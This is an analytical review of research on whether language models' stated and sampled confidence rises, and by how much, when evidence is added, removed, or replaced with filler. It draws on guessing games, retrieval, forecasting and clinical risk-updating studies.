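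Monotonicity is a broader requirement in logic than it is for confidence, because in logic it covers any added premise, not just added *support*. If the evidence guarantees that a claim is true, the claim's probability is 100%, and no further information consistent with that evidence can lower it. If the probability is below 100%, further information might lower it. Pollock did not want to measure the strength of arguments with probabilities, but Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* shows how to treat reasons and defeaters within standard probability theory.

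A mixed-up sample is not support for a worn bearing, so a defeater on its own is not a counterexample to monotonicity. Documents that contain both support and a defeater are harder. Suppose a new report describes the vibration that points to a worn bearing, with its ratio of 4, and mentions in passing that the oil sample came from another pump. The effect of adding the vibration evidence cancels the effect of discarding the oil evidence, so confidence should stay at 50%, but a tester who noticed only the vibration would expect 80%.

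### The rule that survives, and how to test it

The defence of monotonicity is sound in all five kinds of case, but only because it narrows what "support" means. Let $H$ be one fixed claim, $E$ a new item and $K$ everything the reader already knows, including how the item was chosen. If $H$ is neither certain nor impossible given $K$, then

$$P(E \mid H, K) > P(E \mid \text{not } H, K) \quad \text{implies} \quad P(H \mid E, K) > P(H \mid K)$$

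New evidence should raise confidence in a claim if it supports that same claim given everything already known. Evidence may not meet this condition even if it would support the claim on its own, resembles earlier evidence that supported the claim, or supports a narrower claim.

A fair test of a language model has to meet the conditions of this rule, and rule out other reasons for confidence to change:

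- **The claim.** The tester should choose it in advance and ask about it at every stage, even if the model's preferred answer changes.
- **The order.** A label applies only after the particular items that came before. If the tester moves or removes one, the later items need new labels.
- **The source.** The prompt should explain where each item came from and how someone selected it. Otherwise the model has to guess whether it is reading a random sample, an advocate's best argument or a copy.
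- **Room to move.** A model that starts at 99% can hardly become more confident.
- **Evidence against the claim.** A model that becomes more confident whatever it reads will pass a test that contains only support.
- **Length.** The tester needs to know what happens when the prompt grows but the evidence doesn't.

To test whether an extra turn alone raises a model's confidence, Zhang and colleagues replace the newest hint in a guessing game with a placebo, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." They compare the model's confidence before the turn, after the real hint and after the placebo. If confidence rises as much after the placebo as after the hint, the model may be responding to the extra turn rather than to the information in the hint.

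Labels are hardest to get right when the evidence is uncertain, so one solution is to use clues that the claim guarantees. If the secret city is Bogor, the true answer to "Is the city coastal or inland?" has to be "Inland". When the claim makes every clue certain, its probability after $n$ clues is

$$P(H \mid E_1, \dots, E_n) = \frac{P(H)}{P(E_1, \dots, E_n)}$$

Another clue never increases the denominator, because a longer list of facts is never more probable than a shorter one. Confidence in Bogor should therefore never fall, even if the clues overlap or depend on one another. If there are 1,000 equally likely cities and three successive clues leave 400, then 100, then the same 100, the probability of Bogor rises from 0.1% to 0.25%, then to 1%, and stays there. Confidence should not rise after the third clue, because that clue rules out no more cities.

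This works only if the choice of question reveals nothing about the city. It also applies only to evidence that rules out alternatives. An inspection can find particles when the bearing is fine and miss them when it is worn, so a test that uses this kind of evidence needs stated or measured likelihoods, as in the invented protein experiments of Filbry and colleagues.

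## Whether models' confidence rises as information is added

Kim and colleagues tested whether good evidence raises a model's confidence by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the same questions with and without an explanation. The questions came from datasets covering science (SciQ), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and arithmetic (GSM8K). The explanations, which they call golden evidence, came from the same datasets. For an arithmetic problem, the explanation is a worked solution. They measured confidence by stated numbers, token probabilities and agreement between samples. Average confidence rose in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

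They also tried altered explanations:

- **Incomplete:** about half the sentences are missing.
- **Contradictory:** the original comes with false versions of half its sentences.
- **Conflicting:** a false version replaces every sentence.
- **Irrelevant:** the explanation belongs to another question in the same dataset.
- **Coincidental:** the explanation reaches the right answer by guesswork or bad reasoning.

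Each cell below gives stated confidence, then accuracy.

| Evidence | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 67% | 74%, 8% | 93%, 73% | 92%, 24% |
| Golden | 94%, 84% | 100%, 95% | 99%, 92% | 99%, 97% |
| Incomplete | 93%, 77% | 96%, 67% | 95%, 82% | 96%, 77% |
| Contradictory | 95%, 85% | 95%, 78% | 98%, 91% | 96%, 96% |
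| Conflicting | 83%, 57% | 93%, 2% | 88%, 68% | 88%, 17% |
| Irrelevant | 71%, 53% | 77%, 7% | 86%, 70% | 89%, 20% |
| Coincidental | 84%, 85% | 99%, 84% | 90%, 88% | 83%, 54% |

When given false worked solutions to arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 stated 93% confidence but got 2% of the problems right. Its token probabilities also rose from 0.22 to 0.74, and the agreement between its samples rose from 0.42 to 0.84. GPT-3.5 was very poorly calibrated here, but it did respond to evidence. The 93% is its confidence in its own answer, and a false solution is evidence for the false answer it leads to. GPT-3.5 presumably became more confident because it followed the solutions, which it was wrong to trust. GPT-4o became slightly less confident when given the same kind of material, but it still stated 88% confidence while getting 17% right.

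Kim and colleagues report that conflicting evidence had no significant effect on stated confidence (p = 0.99), but their tests compare only six pairs of averages, one for each combination of model and dataset. Confidence fell by 2 to 5 points in five pairs and rose by 19 points in the sixth (GPT-3.5 on arithmetic). These changes cancelled out almost exactly, so the overall average is a poor summary of the results.

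Irrelevant text should not change a model's confidence, but it lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions by 14 points. Accuracy fell by the same amount, so the text also led the model to more wrong answers. An irrelevant explanation cut Gemini-1.5-Flash's stated confidence on science from 93% to 55%, even though its accuracy stayed at about 65%. When Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant text from a different dataset, for example pairing a science question with an arithmetic solution, the results were closer to those with no evidence. Text on a related subject seems to affect models more than text that is obviously out of place.

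Gemini-1.5-Flash is also an exception to the main finding. Golden evidence raised its accuracy on general knowledge from 86% to 91% but lowered its stated confidence from 91% to 88%. Its token probabilities and the agreement between its samples rose.

In the experiment with stronger and weaker versions of an explanation, the stronger version produced higher stated confidence and more agreement, but not reliably higher token probabilities or accuracy. Gemini-1.5-Flash was 98% confident when the explanation cited a reputable source and 82% confident when it cited an anonymous one, though it got about 86% of the questions right either way. This difference in confidence may be reasonable because, although both versions contained the right answer, a reader who can't check an explanation has good reason to give more weight to a reputable source.

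### Clues that arrive one at a time

Kim and colleagues supplied each explanation all at once. Zhang and colleagues released clues one by one and measured confidence after each. They tested four open models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Two of their datasets are the guessing games about secret items and cities. The other two, GRACE and TrickMe, contain quiz questions that have only one right answer from the start but become easier with each clue. One opens with a musician who arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends with the saxophonist who recorded *Giant Steps*. (The answer is Coltrane.)

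After each clue, the models gave their best answer, and the researchers scored each answer for confidence in five ways: a stated number, a stated number after step-by-step reasoning, agreement between samples, P(True) and P(Sufficient). P(Sufficient) is the probability that the model says yes when asked whether the clues are enough to settle the answer.

To measure calibration, Zhang and colleagues put dialogues of different lengths on the same scale, so that turn 3 of 6 and turn 5 of 10 both counted as halfway. They compared average confidence with average accuracy at each stage and averaged the gaps. For stated confidence scores and P(True), the gap was between 32 and 96 percentage points. In the city game, for example, Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer on 19% of turns, but its P(True) was 80 points too high. Agreement between samples was usually the best calibrated measure on the quiz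 questions.

P(Sufficient) had a gap of only 5 points for Llama-3.1-70B in the city game, but the paper's appendix gives 35 points for the same model, game and measure, so the figure needs confirmation. Even a small gap could be misleading because the method, like the ECE, compares only averages. A perfect sufficiency score should also be lower than accuracy at first, since some early guesses will be right by luck.

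Confidence in the current answer usually rose over a dialogue, but how steadily depended greatly on the measure. These are the values of Kendall's tau for the city game, where 1 means that confidence rose every time:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-70B, current answer | Llama-3.1-70B, true answer | Qwen2.5-72B, current answer | Qwen2.5-72B, true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
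| Stated number after reasoning | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Across all models, datasets and measures, tau was higher for the true answer in 74 of 80 comparisons. The six exceptions all involved stated numbers.

The difference is largest for agreement between samples, and an invented dialogue shows why. Suppose a model answers 20 times after each clue to Bogor:

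| Latest clue | Most common answer | Samples that say Bogor |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Tokyo (14 of 20) | 0 |
| Inland | Delhi (9 of 20) | 0 |
| Tropical | Chiang Mai (10 of 20) | 3 |
| Southeast Asia | Bogor (12 of 20) | 12 |

Agreement on the current answer starts at 70%, then moves to 45%, 50% and 60%, which gives a tau of zero. It dropped at first because a good clue ruled out the popular guess the model began with. Agreement on Bogor starts at 0%, then moves to 0%, 15% and 60%, for a tau of 0.83. The clues had to fit Bogor, so they couldn't rule it out, and confidence in it had room to rise from zero.

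A low tau for the current answer is therefore weak evidence that a model handles clues badly. The tau for the true answer is a better test, but users can't compute it because they don't know the answer.

Keeping only the dialogues that ended in success also biases the test toward finding a rise in confidence. The results show how confidence changes when clues lead to the answer, but they don't show that extra information usually makes models more confident, because conversations in which the clues led nowhere are missing.

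The filter may favour P(Sufficient) too, because this measure is based on almost the same judgment the Guesser had to make before a dialogue could end, which was whether the clues were sufficient. If the tested models judge clues as the Guesser did, their sufficiency scores should jump at the end of every dialogue. On the quiz questions, which didn't go through this filter, P(Sufficient) had the highest tau for the current answer with both Llama models, but with neither Qwen model.

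### Information or just another turn?

Zhang and colleagues ran their placebo test, which replaces a real hint with filler, on four models and two games using five measures, for a total of 40 comparisons. Real hints changed confidence significantly in 27 of them, and placebos did so in 18.

The placebo figure is the more surprising one. If filler had no effect, about 2 of the 40 comparisons would reach significance by chance. Both counts include falls as well as rises, however, so you need to look at the individual changes. These are the average scores in the city game, in percent:

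| Model | P(True) before | After placebo | After real hint | P(Sufficient) before | After placebo | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 85 | 83 | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88 | 88 | 95 | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 36 | 50 | 41 | 20 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52 | 67 | 81 | 65 | 53 | 52 |

Filler raised P(True) by 12 points in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more than a real hint did, and by 15 points in Qwen2.5-72B. It had little effect on the other two models. In the game Twenty Questions, filler lowered P(True) by an average of 4 points. The rise therefore seems to depend on the model and the game, and isn't a general effect of longer conversations.

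Filler lowered P(Sufficient) in seven of the eight combinations of model and game. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a strength because the measure "penalizes" useless turns, and it does make filler easier to distinguish from most real hints. But the earlier clues are still there after the filler, so they are exactly as sufficient as before, and a drop from 41% to 20% is a mistake. The measure has another problem with Qwen2.5-72B, whose P(Sufficient) fell by 13 points after a real hint, about as much as after filler, although it rose very consistently over whole dialogues.

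*Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) used repeated examples as filler to separate the effect of added information from that of added length. The study gave models solved examples of a task before each question and measured the entropy of their answers. The examples were not evidence for any one answer, but they showed the models what kind of answer the task required. On both news classification and puzzles about the order of five objects, Llama-3.1-8B became less uncertain when it read additional, different examples, but not when it read the same 4 or 10 examples repeatedly. The drop in uncertainty therefore came from the added information rather than the added length.

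More examples usually reduced uncertainty, though not for every question. When Llama-3.1-8B read 128 examples instead of 4 before classifying a news story, its uncertainty fell for 91% of the stories and rose for 9%. On puzzles about the order of three objects, reading 40 examples instead of 4 increased its uncertainty for 51% of the questions and reduced it for 38%. With 240 examples, its uncertainty fell for 62% and rose for 35%. A model may need many examples before they reduce its uncertainty on a hard task, and testing only up to 40 would have suggested that they increase it. Mistral-7B also improved fairly steadily, but Qwen1.5-7B was erratic on the harder puzzles.

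The form of the evidence can affect a model's confidence even when the content stays the same. Zhang and colleagues replaced the clues in a dialogue with a short summary of them. Average accuracy barely changed, but Qwen2.5-7B's P(Sufficient) in the game of twenty questions fell from 63% to 13%. Any details the summary left out are unlikely to explain a 50-point drop.

### Taking text away

Researchers can also run the experiment backwards, by starting with enough text to answer a question and removing some of it. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, gave GPT-4o-mini 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question appears in an accompanying paragraph. The model received the whole paragraph, a part of it from the beginning, or none of it. It answered each version ten times. From these answers, van Buuren computed confidence, meaning the share of samples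 that gave the most common answer, and entropy. (The model never stated how confident it was.)

Confidence fell as text was removed, but more slowly than accuracy. The clearest results come from 148 questions that van Buuren selected because the model depended on the paragraph to answer them. With the full text, all ten samples gave the right answer to each of these questions. Without it, only 5% of the answers were right, but an average of 52% of the samples still agreed with one another. Confidence should have fallen as far as accuracy did, but it fell only about half as far.

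Entropy followed accuracy more closely than confidence did, because it also takes account of the less common answers. Suppose half the samples give one answer. If the other half all give a second answer, the entropy is 1 bit, but if they split evenly among five other answers, it is 2.2 bits. Confidence is 50% in both cases.

Entropy had only a modest advantage over confidence. With half of each paragraph, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across the full set of questions, while confidence explained 19%. The 148 selected questions make entropy look better than it is, because van Buuren chose them partly for having high entropy without the paragraph and almost none with it. Entropy also fails to detect a mistake that a model makes every time. One question asks what AFC stands for in a paragraph about the Super Bowl. With the paragraph, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "American Football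 Conference". Without it, the model consistently gave the name of the Asian football body. The paragraph raised the probability of the right answer from 0% to 100%, while confidence and entropy stayed the same. About 10% of the 400 questions were like this.

### Relevant text that doesn't settle the question

A document may be about the right subject without containing the answer. This often happens in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and gives them to the model with the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label retrieved text as sufficient if it supported a plausible, definite answer. The labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. The retrieved text was insufficient for 55% of the questions in MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts.

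Models declined fewer questions when given retrieved text. The share they declined fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text made more questions answerable. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes a model more confident, but they didn't test this by measuring how confidence changed. A model might also answer more often because it treats the documents as a sign that the user expects an answer.

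The models still got 35% to 62% of the questions right when the text was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by chance. In others, the text supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would therefore lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

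A better test would measure both confidence and the chance of a right answer as the evidence changes. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, did this with Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B. These four models are much newer than those in the other experiments. The researchers gave a model different parts of the evidence for the same question and sampled ten answers from each part. The share of right answers measures how sufficient that evidence is for that model. Before the model answered, they also asked it to choose between answering and seeking more information, and they took its probability of choosing to answer as its confidence.

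Some of the questions come from MuSiQue and need three facts in a chain, such as the author of a novel, the university the author attended, and the year that university opened. Accuracy stayed near zero until the model had the paragraph with the last fact. With only the first two paragraphs, one model answered correctly 6% of the time, but its confidence was 0.71.

Length can't explain this, because Li and colleagues always showed the model three paragraphs, except when it had only the question, and filled any gaps with related but unhelpful ones. The models' confidence rose with each useful paragraph, even when they didn't have enough information to complete the chain of reasoning. Confidence that rises with every supporting paragraph satisfies monotonicity, but here it would also lead a search system to stop one document too early.

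A medical example shows the same problem. A two-day-old boy has a swollen abdomen and is vomiting bile. Given only the history, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in 20% of samples, with a confidence of 0.96. Adding an X-ray that showed a blockage but not its cause raised success to 40% and confidence to 0.99. Adding a biopsy that settled the diagnosis raised success to 100%, but confidence was already too high to rise much further.

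### Can one fact make a model more confidently wrong?

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) claims that giving a model one confirmed fact from a chain makes it state wrong answers more confidently, and that the effect disappears once the model has all the facts. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 160 three-fact questions from MuSiQue. The key score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

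Lathkar estimated confidence from the wording of each answer, using signs such as hedging phrases and the number of names. These scores measure how well that estimate predicts that another retrieval method, which searches a graph of linked facts, would produce a better answer. They don't measure how often the model is confidently wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0.656, if you randomly picked one question where the graph method did better and one where it didn't, the original answer to the first would sound more confident about 66% of the time.

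Lathkar also decided which method was better before adding any facts and did not update those labels. If an added fact led the model to a correct and confident answer, that answer could raise the score, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model made more confident mistakes.

The rise is also small. With 160 questions, a score like this has a standard error of at least 0.04, about the size of the whole rise from 0.613 to 0.656. Using the same questions each time makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the reported significance levels are for the separate scores, not the difference between them. The pattern doesn't clearly appear in other models. Claude Haiku's score was highest after two facts, and Llama-3.1-8B's did not rise after one. Lathkar's explanation is that weaker models need more facts before the effect appears, but this would have to be tested on new models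 and questions.

The broader idea, that incomplete evidence can make a model far too confident, has better support. Li and colleagues measured confidence and success directly, and found confidence of 0.71 with a success rate of 6% when the chain was incomplete. Confidence kept rising, rather than falling, when the chain was completed, and success caught up with it.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

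Li and colleagues argue that calibration is not enough when the evidence changes. A model that states the same confidence with and without the decisive paragraph can still be calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint that it should look for the paragraph. They therefore add a second requirement. If $c$ is confidence, $p$ is the chance of a right answer, and $s$ and $t$ are two sets of evidence for the same question, then

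$$c_t - c_s \approx p_t - p_s$$

Under this standard, adding a supporting document should raise a model's confidence only if the document makes the model more likely to answer correctly, and should lower it if the document misleads the model. The standard is closer to the accuracy view than to monotonicity, but it also applies to how confidence changes as information is added.

In the untrained models, changes in confidence only weakly tracked changes in success. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.45 across the four models and three datasets, two of them sets of medical cases. Li and colleagues then trained each model to match its confidence to its measured success rate on many different sets of evidence. On MuSiQue, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.72 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.43 to 0.63 for Kimi K2.6. Brier scores improved by 20 to 60% across all the models and datasets. Training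 also lowered confidence from 0.71 to 0.16 when models were given the first two paragraphs of a chain.

Much of this improvement required varied evidence. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on questions with complete evidence, it learned which questions were hard but did worse on every measure. They also trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success without seeing any of its answers. Qwen's predictions had Brier scores at least as good as those of Kimi K2.6 after the same training, so a separate model can judge whether the evidence is enough. Both versions need training questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right.

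## Whether models change their beliefs by the right amount and for the right reason

A test that checks only whether confidence rises doesn't show whether it rises by the right amount. For that, researchers also need to know how strong the evidence is, and written evidence seldom comes with a stated strength. They have calculated the strength from the model's own probabilities, taken it from the rules of a game, or used human forecasters as a guide.

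### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so updates are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. With base-2 logarithms, adding one unit doubles the odds. The oil report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should add 2 units whether the model starts at 20% or at 95%.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used each model's own probabilities to calculate how far it should move. For two possible answers A and B and a piece of evidence E, they compare

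$$\text{expected} = \log \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \qquad \text{observed} = \log \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} - \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

For a coherent model, the two numbers would be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over many pairs of answers and pieces of evidence.

One set of their prompts concerns favourite authors. Suppose that, given the prompt "My favourite author is", a model assigns "Jane Austen" a probability of 2% and "William Shakespeare" 4%, so the odds on Austen against Shakespeare are 1 to 2. If the prompt begins with "I prefer reading social observers", the probabilities become 6% and 3%, and the odds become 2 to 1. This fourfold rise in the odds is an observed update of 2 units.

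To find the expected update, the researchers reverse the prompt. They tell the model in one run that the favourite author is Austen and in another that it is Shakespeare, and measure the probability of "social observers" each time. If the phrase is 16 times as probable after Austen, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare should have risen 16-fold, which is 4 units. The model updated in the right direction but only half as far as its own probabilities implied.

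The coefficient can't detect this error if the model makes it consistently:

| Odds should change by | Expected update | Odds do change by | Observed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 16 | 4 | × 4 | 2 |
| × 4 | 2 | × 2 | 1 |
| × 1/4 | −2 | × 1/2 | −1 |

The correlation here is 1 because the observed update is always half the expected one. The shortfall shows up in the slope of the line through the points, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

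Imran and colleagues tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. The coefficient rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and the largest Qwen 2.5 model. The slopes were only 0.30 to 0.48, at which the oil report would take the pump model from 20% to between 27% and 33%, rather than to 50%.

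The slopes may exaggerate how much the models under-update. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its style and grammar as well as its meaning, so the expected updates contain noise that flattens the fitted line even if the model handles the meaning correctly. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for evidence to which the models assigned lower probability. They suggest that this is related to the under-updating but do not identify its cause.

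Between 64% and 76% of updates went in the expected direction. The rest are not all clear errors, because the researchers deliberately included evidence that favoured none of the answers. The expected update for such evidence should be close to zero, so its sign is nearly arbitrary.

A correlation avoids a weakness of the average gap between expected and observed updates. The average gap measures size directly, but a model that considered all text equally probable would get a perfect score because both updates would be zero. A forecaster who always answers 50% exploits the same weakness in other coherence tests. Imran and colleagues think this may explain why Fluri and colleagues, who used an error measure, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It is safest to report the correlation and the slope together.

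Neither shows whether the model's likelihoods are right, so a model that treated metal particles as a sign of a healthy bearing could still get a perfect score.

### Updates that shrink as evidence accumulates

In a game with known rules, researchers can calculate the expected update without relying on the model's likelihoods. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses a repeated game in which the opponent is one of two types. In one prompt, the first type plays action A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time. Every A should therefore multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and every B should multiply them by about 0.51. The opponent's strategy never changes, so a move in round 15 is as informative as the same move in round 1.

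The researchers asked the model for its belief about the opponent, and they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the opponent's type from the model's internal activations. In the early rounds, the beliefs read from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount, with a slope near 1. Later the slope fell well below 1, and the coefficient for these internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and a word game about a hidden impostor, it fell that far by the third turn.

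GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline in their stated beliefs. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason on a scratchpad before answering.

Late errors of this kind may reduce accuracy only slightly if the model is already nearly certain. At odds of 1,000 to 1, another A should raise its confidence from 99.90% to 99.96%. On the logarithmic scale, this change is as large as one from 50% to 69%. The decline would matter much more if the opponent could change strategy, or if the model had settled on the wrong type and needed the later moves to correct the mistake.

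### News and forecasts

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses people as the standard, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio of a news story. Its test, EvolveCast, takes yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. When someone commented on a question, the researchers looked for a related news item from the preceding week. They then asked a model for two forecasts, one as of the question's date and one as of the news item's date with the item in the prompt. For 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, they compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

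The six models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, and the other three were their ordinary counterparts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often change their forecasts in the right direction but by too little. Their figures don't clearly support either claim. They sorted changes into up, down and no change, and the models' changes matched the crowd's 21% to 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

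The coarse scale may be part of the reason. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and any change in the forecast counted as movement. If the crowd moved from 60% to 62%, a model could match it only by moving a full point. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of R1, agreed with the crowd 49% of the time instead of 34%.

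The models' changes differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 percentage points (the square root of the average squared difference), which is a large error. Because the differences are squared, this figure can't show whether the models moved too little or too much. The crowd may also have reacted to other news, or to a deadline getting closer.

More evidence did not help these models judge which way the crowd would move. Giving them every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, lowered agreement with the crowd from 35% to 32% in one of the two larger reasoning models and from 34% to 30% in the other. The smallest model hardly changed.

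### Calculating an update or writing one

If models are poor at judging how much to change their beliefs, they might do better to estimate the strength of each piece of evidence and let Bayes' rule calculate the new probability. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared the two approaches in an AI agent that searches the web to answer forecasting questions. After each search, the agent writes down a probability and a summary of the evidence for and against. Murphy then applied an explicit Bayesian calculation to the same search results.

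For each result, Gemini-3-Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if it were not. With ratings $r_1$ and $r_0$, the calculation is

$$\log \text{posterior odds} = \log \text{prior odds} + \alpha \sum \log \frac{r_1 + 0.5}{r_0 + 0.5}$$

If an article gets an 8 and a 3, its ratio is 8.5/3.5, or 2.4. The factor $\alpha$ reduces the weight of every article, because several may repeat the same facts. With $\alpha$ at 0.35, the ratio shrinks to about 1.4, which raises a forecast of 50% to 58%.

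| Method, on 80 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Keep the starting forecast | 0.136 |
| Best explicit Bayesian calculation | 0.117 |
| Probability written by the agent | 0.088 |

(These are ordinary Brier scores, converted from the index that Murphy reports.) The explicit method lost even though Murphy chose the best $\alpha$ for each version using the same 80 questions, which gave that method an advantage. When Gemini-3-Flash rated the raw search results without any context, the best $\alpha$ was 0.05, which gives the evidence almost no weight. Rating short summaries and taking account of earlier evidence worked better.

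Murphy's agent had to judge from ordinary text how strong the evidence was and how much of it was new, and a written judgement worked better than Bayes' formula. This doesn't count against Bayes' rule itself, because the formula used a rating of how typical a text seems, which is only a rough substitute for its likelihood. In the protein experiments of Filbry and colleagues, the prompt supplied the likelihoods, and reasoning models came close to the exact answer.

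One of the agent's runs also contains a large change that Bayes' rule doesn't describe. The agent was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its forecast rose to 65% when it learned that the president had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed and that Google Maps had changed its label. The forecast stayed there through several more searches, then fell to 28% in the final answer without any new evidence. The agent had combined two facts it already knew, that the site's maps were fixed images and that someone would have to edit them by hand. The name did not appear in time. Bayes' rule assumes that a reasoner immediately sees everything its evidence implies, so a sudden change without new evidence may be a late correction rather than a mistake.

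### Bad news and good news

A patient's condition can improve as well as worsen, so a medical model has to lower its risk estimates as readily as it raises them. Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. The model estimated each patient's risk of needing a breathing tube and mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang then invented new measurements, keeping the patient's history and the model's previous estimate the same. In the strongest version, the breathing rate changed by 14 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation by 7 points and the oxygen supply by 4 litres a minute, all for the worse or all for the better.

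| Change in the measurements | Average effect of worsening | Average effect of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

Qwen3-8B changed its estimates much more after bad news than after good news. A model that overreacts to bad news will tend to drift toward higher estimates, and this predictable drift violates the martingale property. But unequal changes in percentage points don't prove that the model overreacted. The next table shows what Bayes' rule requires for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and for equally strong evidence in the other direction.

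| Starting risk | After bad news | After good news | Share of available room used, bad news | Share of available room used, good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% (+33) | 10% (−20) | 47% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% (+30) | 20% (−30) | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 90% (+20) | 37% (−33) | 68% | 47% |

A patient who starts with a risk estimate of 30% should change it more after bad news than after equally strong good news. Because the starting point limits how far an estimate can move, Zeng and Zhang divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction. The asymmetry remains for moderate and strong evidence. However, as the last two columns show, this correction makes a perfect Bayesian seem to favour good news at low risks and bad news at high ones. Measuring changes in log-odds would have avoided this problem.

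The result for low starting risks is the hardest to dismiss. Correct updating should make the corrected measure lean toward good news there, but it leaned toward bad news more strongly than at any other starting risk. The measurements themselves may explain even this result. The researchers kept the invented measurements within physiological limits, and a patient whose oxygen saturation is 96% can lose 7 points but can't gain 7. The improvement may therefore have been weaker evidence than the deterioration, especially in healthier patients. The model clearly responds unequally to good and bad news, but we can't call this an error without knowing how strongly each set of measurements predicts ventilation.

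Qwen3-8B did better in two control conditions that gave it no new evidence. Its average estimate never changed when it was told there were no new measurements, and 97% of its estimates stayed exactly the same when the old measurements were restated. In the guessing games, by contrast, some models changed their confidence after placebo turns.

### An old answer that counts as new evidence

In a long conversation, a model reads its own earlier answers along with the evidence. Zeng and Zhang tested how an earlier estimate affects a new one by keeping the patient's current measurements the same and changing only the previous risk estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by an average of 26 points. The effect was 24 points when the model predicted whether patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

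The right size for this effect depends on what the earlier number represents. If it summarized information that is no longer in the prompt, it could serve as a prior, and the new estimates should differ by far more than 26 points. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior of 10% to 31% and a prior of 90% to 97%. If the earlier number came from measurements that are still in the prompt, it adds no information and the estimates should not differ.

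The experiment was close to the second case, because all the assessments took place within 24 hours of admission to intensive care and each prompt summarized the previous 24 hours. The earlier estimate would have rested on nearly the same measurements, so counting it as well is like counting a copy of the oil report. A model could reasonably suspect that the earlier assessor had noticed something else, but the researchers left the fields for supporting evidence blank.

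With real sequences of measurements and the model's real earlier answers, showing the model its previous assessment increased the error of 46% of later estimates and reduced the error of 30%. The average error rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, though in one it rose by only 0.4 points. Qwen3-8B was very poor at the task even without the earlier assessments. Its Brier score was 0.281 without them and 0.284 with them, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A model with more medical skill might benefit from its earlier answers, or at least lose less accuracy when shown them.

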